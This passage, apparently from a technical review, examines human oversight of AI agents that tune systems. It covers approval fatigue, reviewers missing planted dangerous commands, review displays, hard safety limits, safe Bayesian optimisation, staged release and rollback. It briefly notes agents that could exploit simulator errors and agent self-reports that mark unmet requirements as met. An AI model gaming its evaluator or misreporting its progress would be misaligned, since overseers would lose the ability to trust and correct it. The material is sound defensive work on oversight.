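Many agents stop before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would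 have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default in its product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk. The classifier's results don't include how often it blocked harmless commands.

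*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks for approval 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times, because reviewers get tired. The decline in Anthropic's study supports this. But testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often would not be enough.

Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, typically showing a command but not its effects. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains to run.

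Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

### Review of agents' code

Scrutiny of the code itself may also decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review among people's earliest reviews to 0.79 among their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period,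 so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code could explain both the higher approval rate and the drop in comments. The study had no direct measure of code quality.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human-written one. The two studies are compatible because reviewers can start with stricter standards for agents and relax them with experience. People may also overstate in a survey how careful they are.

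Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The second result is a reason for a tuning agent to submit one small change at a time.

Review leads to corrections. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Hassan, 2025) examined 567 changes developers made with Claude Code. Projects accepted 83.8% of them, and 45.1% of the accepted changes needed revision first. These figures don't include errors that reviewers missed.

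### What helps a reviewer decide

The evidence shown to reviewers affects how many harmful requests they approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four displays with 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the reviewer can spot the violation only by knowing where the file's data came from.

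| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

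Most of the improvement came from adding information. Linking the steps gave a further adjusted improvement of 7.9 points, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made participants more alert than they would be at work. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests when using the best display.

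A tuning agent can move a setting far from its original value through a series of small changes. If a reviewer approves five successive increases of 10% each, the setting ends up 61% above where it started. The reviewer should therefore see the original value next to the latest one.

A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers that an agent had found on the web. A new display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the old one. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

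The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. In a tuning loop, a display should instead take its values from the evaluator's output and the running system.

### Tuning accelerators and databases

Particle accelerators have hundreds of adjustable settings, and a bad value can interrupt other people's work. *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language* (Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher, 2024) reports an early test in which 14 language models tried to focus and steer a simulated beam with five magnets. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, reduced the beam's error by 50% on average. Bayesian optimisation reduced it by 93%, and an optimiser trained for the task by 99%.

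Those models are now long out of date, but the failures show how much unrestricted exploration can increase error. In the simulator, where failures did no harm, random search ended with an average error almost six times the starting value, and Mistral 7B with one of the prompts reached nine times the starting value.

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, used an agent on a working machine, the Advanced Light Source in California. Its beam serves more than 40 experimental stations, and any interruption causes a delay of at least 30 minutes. The agent wrote and ran a script that moved magnets through a range of positions while measuring the beam's size. The user had limited the range to positions from the previous three days, and an operator had to approve any command that changed the machine. Preparation took minutes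 instead of hours. This was one planned measurement, so it doesn't show that operators could review hundreds of tuning trials as carefully.

Yang and colleagues compared AgenticDB with four other tuning methods, each with up to 100 minutes per task. AgenticDB's best configurations outperformed those of the strongest competitor by an average of 118.1% across the tasks. All the experiments ran on a test server with standard workloads, so a bad configuration could not affect customers.

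### Ranges, step limits and simulation

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend building safety limits into the control software or the agent's tools, and never relying on the agent to respect them. Their other rules limit how fast the agent can send commands, reject commands to equipment that is already busy, and let an operator take over immediately. A person should confirm any action the facility can't undo.

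*Lightfall* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a real X-ray beamline, where an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out a scan in May 2026. The device controllers refuse unsafe commands from both humans and agents. Like PROCTOR's mechanical checks, these limits do not depend on a model's judgment.

An allowed range restricts the values a setting can take, and a step limit restricts how far it can move in one trial. For example, with a range of 10 to 100 and a step limit of 5, an agent that starts at 50 needs at least ten trials to reach 100, so operators have several chances to notice a problem. The step limit also slows the search, which may get stuck if a good value lies beyond a poor region.

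Limits on single settings don't catch harmful combinations. For example, PostgreSQL cannot start if its log records the minimum amount of detail while the setting for copying that log to other servers is above zero, even though each value is valid alone. AgenticDB therefore checks ranges, hardware limits and known conflicts between settings before it applies a configuration.

Simulation lets an agent explore before it operates the real equipment. In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026), agents improved the procedure for establishing a stable beam in a planned ring. A procedure succeeded if at least 80 of 100 simulated particles survived 500 turns. Each condition had four separate campaigns of 40 experiments. Failures in simulation could not damage a machine, but an agent may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, so the selected procedure still needs cautious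 tests on the real ring.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may try a risky setting because it looks promising. At the SuperKEKB accelerator in Japan, some settings increase the stray particles around the beam so much that the machine shuts the beam down. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds features to keep the level of these particles below a threshold during tuning.

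Safe Bayesian optimisation handles such limits with a second statistical model, which predicts a safety measure for each setting *x*. The model gives a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is usually larger far from the settings already tried. If higher values are safer and the limit is *h*, the program may try a setting only if

μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*) ≥ *h*,

where β determines how cautious the search is. Suppose *h* is 3.0 and β is 2:

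- A setting with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a lower bound of 2.8, so the program refuses it.
- A setting with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a lower bound of 3.2, so the program allows it, although its predicted value is lower.

The program can then reduce the uncertainty by testing permitted settings close to the refused one. If the first standard deviation falls to 0.4 and the mean stays at 4.0, the lower bound rises to 3.2 and the setting is permitted. For a quantity that must stay below a limit, the program checks the upper bound instead, as in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019).

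If β is 2 and the prediction errors are normally distributed, a setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. With 100 such settings and independent errors, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 90%. In the theory, β is therefore chosen so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with a stated probability.

That guarantee assumes that the search starts from settings known to be safe, that measurement noise rarely produces extreme values, and that the model correctly describes how the safety measure varies between settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the last assumption depends in practice on how the engineer chooses and calibrates the model.

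The standard proof also requires a known upper bound on how irregular the safety function can be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that this requirement causes safety problems in practice, and proposes a version that needs only a limit on how steeply the function can change. The function must also stay the same during the search, but a database setting that was safe at night may be unsafe under the daytime workload.

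A program could apply the same rule to numerical settings that a language model proposes. It is much harder to apply to free-form code edits, because the statistical model requires a measure of how similar a new configuration is to those already tested.

### Staged release and rollback

Test servers and simulators can't reproduce everything that happens in a live service. In a staged release, engineers first send a small share of traffic to the new configuration and compare it with the old one over the same period. They increase the share in steps if nothing goes wrong.

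The first stage must last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and a new configuration doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for training runs, engineers need about 23,500 requests on each configuration to detect this. If the new configuration gets 1% of the traffic, that takes almost two and a half days and causes about 24 extra failures. A full release would cause about 2,350 in the same time. An alarm on the full traffic could detect this fault within an hour, so staging helps most with faults that develop slowly, such as a gradual loss of free memory. Staging is impossible on equipment where all users share one beam.

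Automatic rollback returns the system to the last safe configuration when a measurement crosses a limit chosen in advance. If a change makes AgenticDB's database fail, a recovery program reads the logs and tries to repair the configuration. If it can't, it restores the previous safe settings, restarts the database if necessary, and confirms that the service is available. Engineers should test this process before a real failure occurs.

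Rollback restores the earlier settings, but it can't undo everything that happened while the bad ones were active. It can't recover transactions lost in a power failure, retrieve data sent to the wrong person, repair damaged equipment or give experimenters back their beam time. It may also leave the cause of the problem in place. For example, restoring train.py from Git would not have removed the linter.

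### When less review makes sense

The earlier formula for checks before a run also applies to human approval. Suppose 1% of changes are harmful and a reviewer catches half of them. If a bad change wastes one five-minute trial, each review saves an average of 1.5 seconds. If it stops the beam at 40 experimental stations for 30 minutes, it wastes 20 station-hours, and each review saves an average of six minutes of station time. Reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took over 30 seconds per decision with full evidence, so approval would save more time than it takes only in the second case.

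Reviewing all 700 changes in Karpathy's longer campaign at 38.6 seconds each would have taken seven and a half hours, compared with about 13 minutes for only the 20 or so that the agent kept. Reading code properly may take longer. Rejected changes need little attention if the agent works in an isolated environment and a script can restore the previous file.

The argument is weaker when a trial that uses few resources can have effects outside that environment, or when one undetected fault affects many trials. Every run in the O'Reilly case used few resources and was reversible, yet the linter still wasted hours. Approving each change would probably not have helped, because the proposed values looked correct. An automatic alert after several trials without improvement could have led the engineer to check the logs sooner.

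When Wu and colleagues asked developers in their survey what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes forms of oversight that go beyond approving single actions, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, marking irreversible steps and redirecting the agent during a task. Anthropic argues for fewer approval requests but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.
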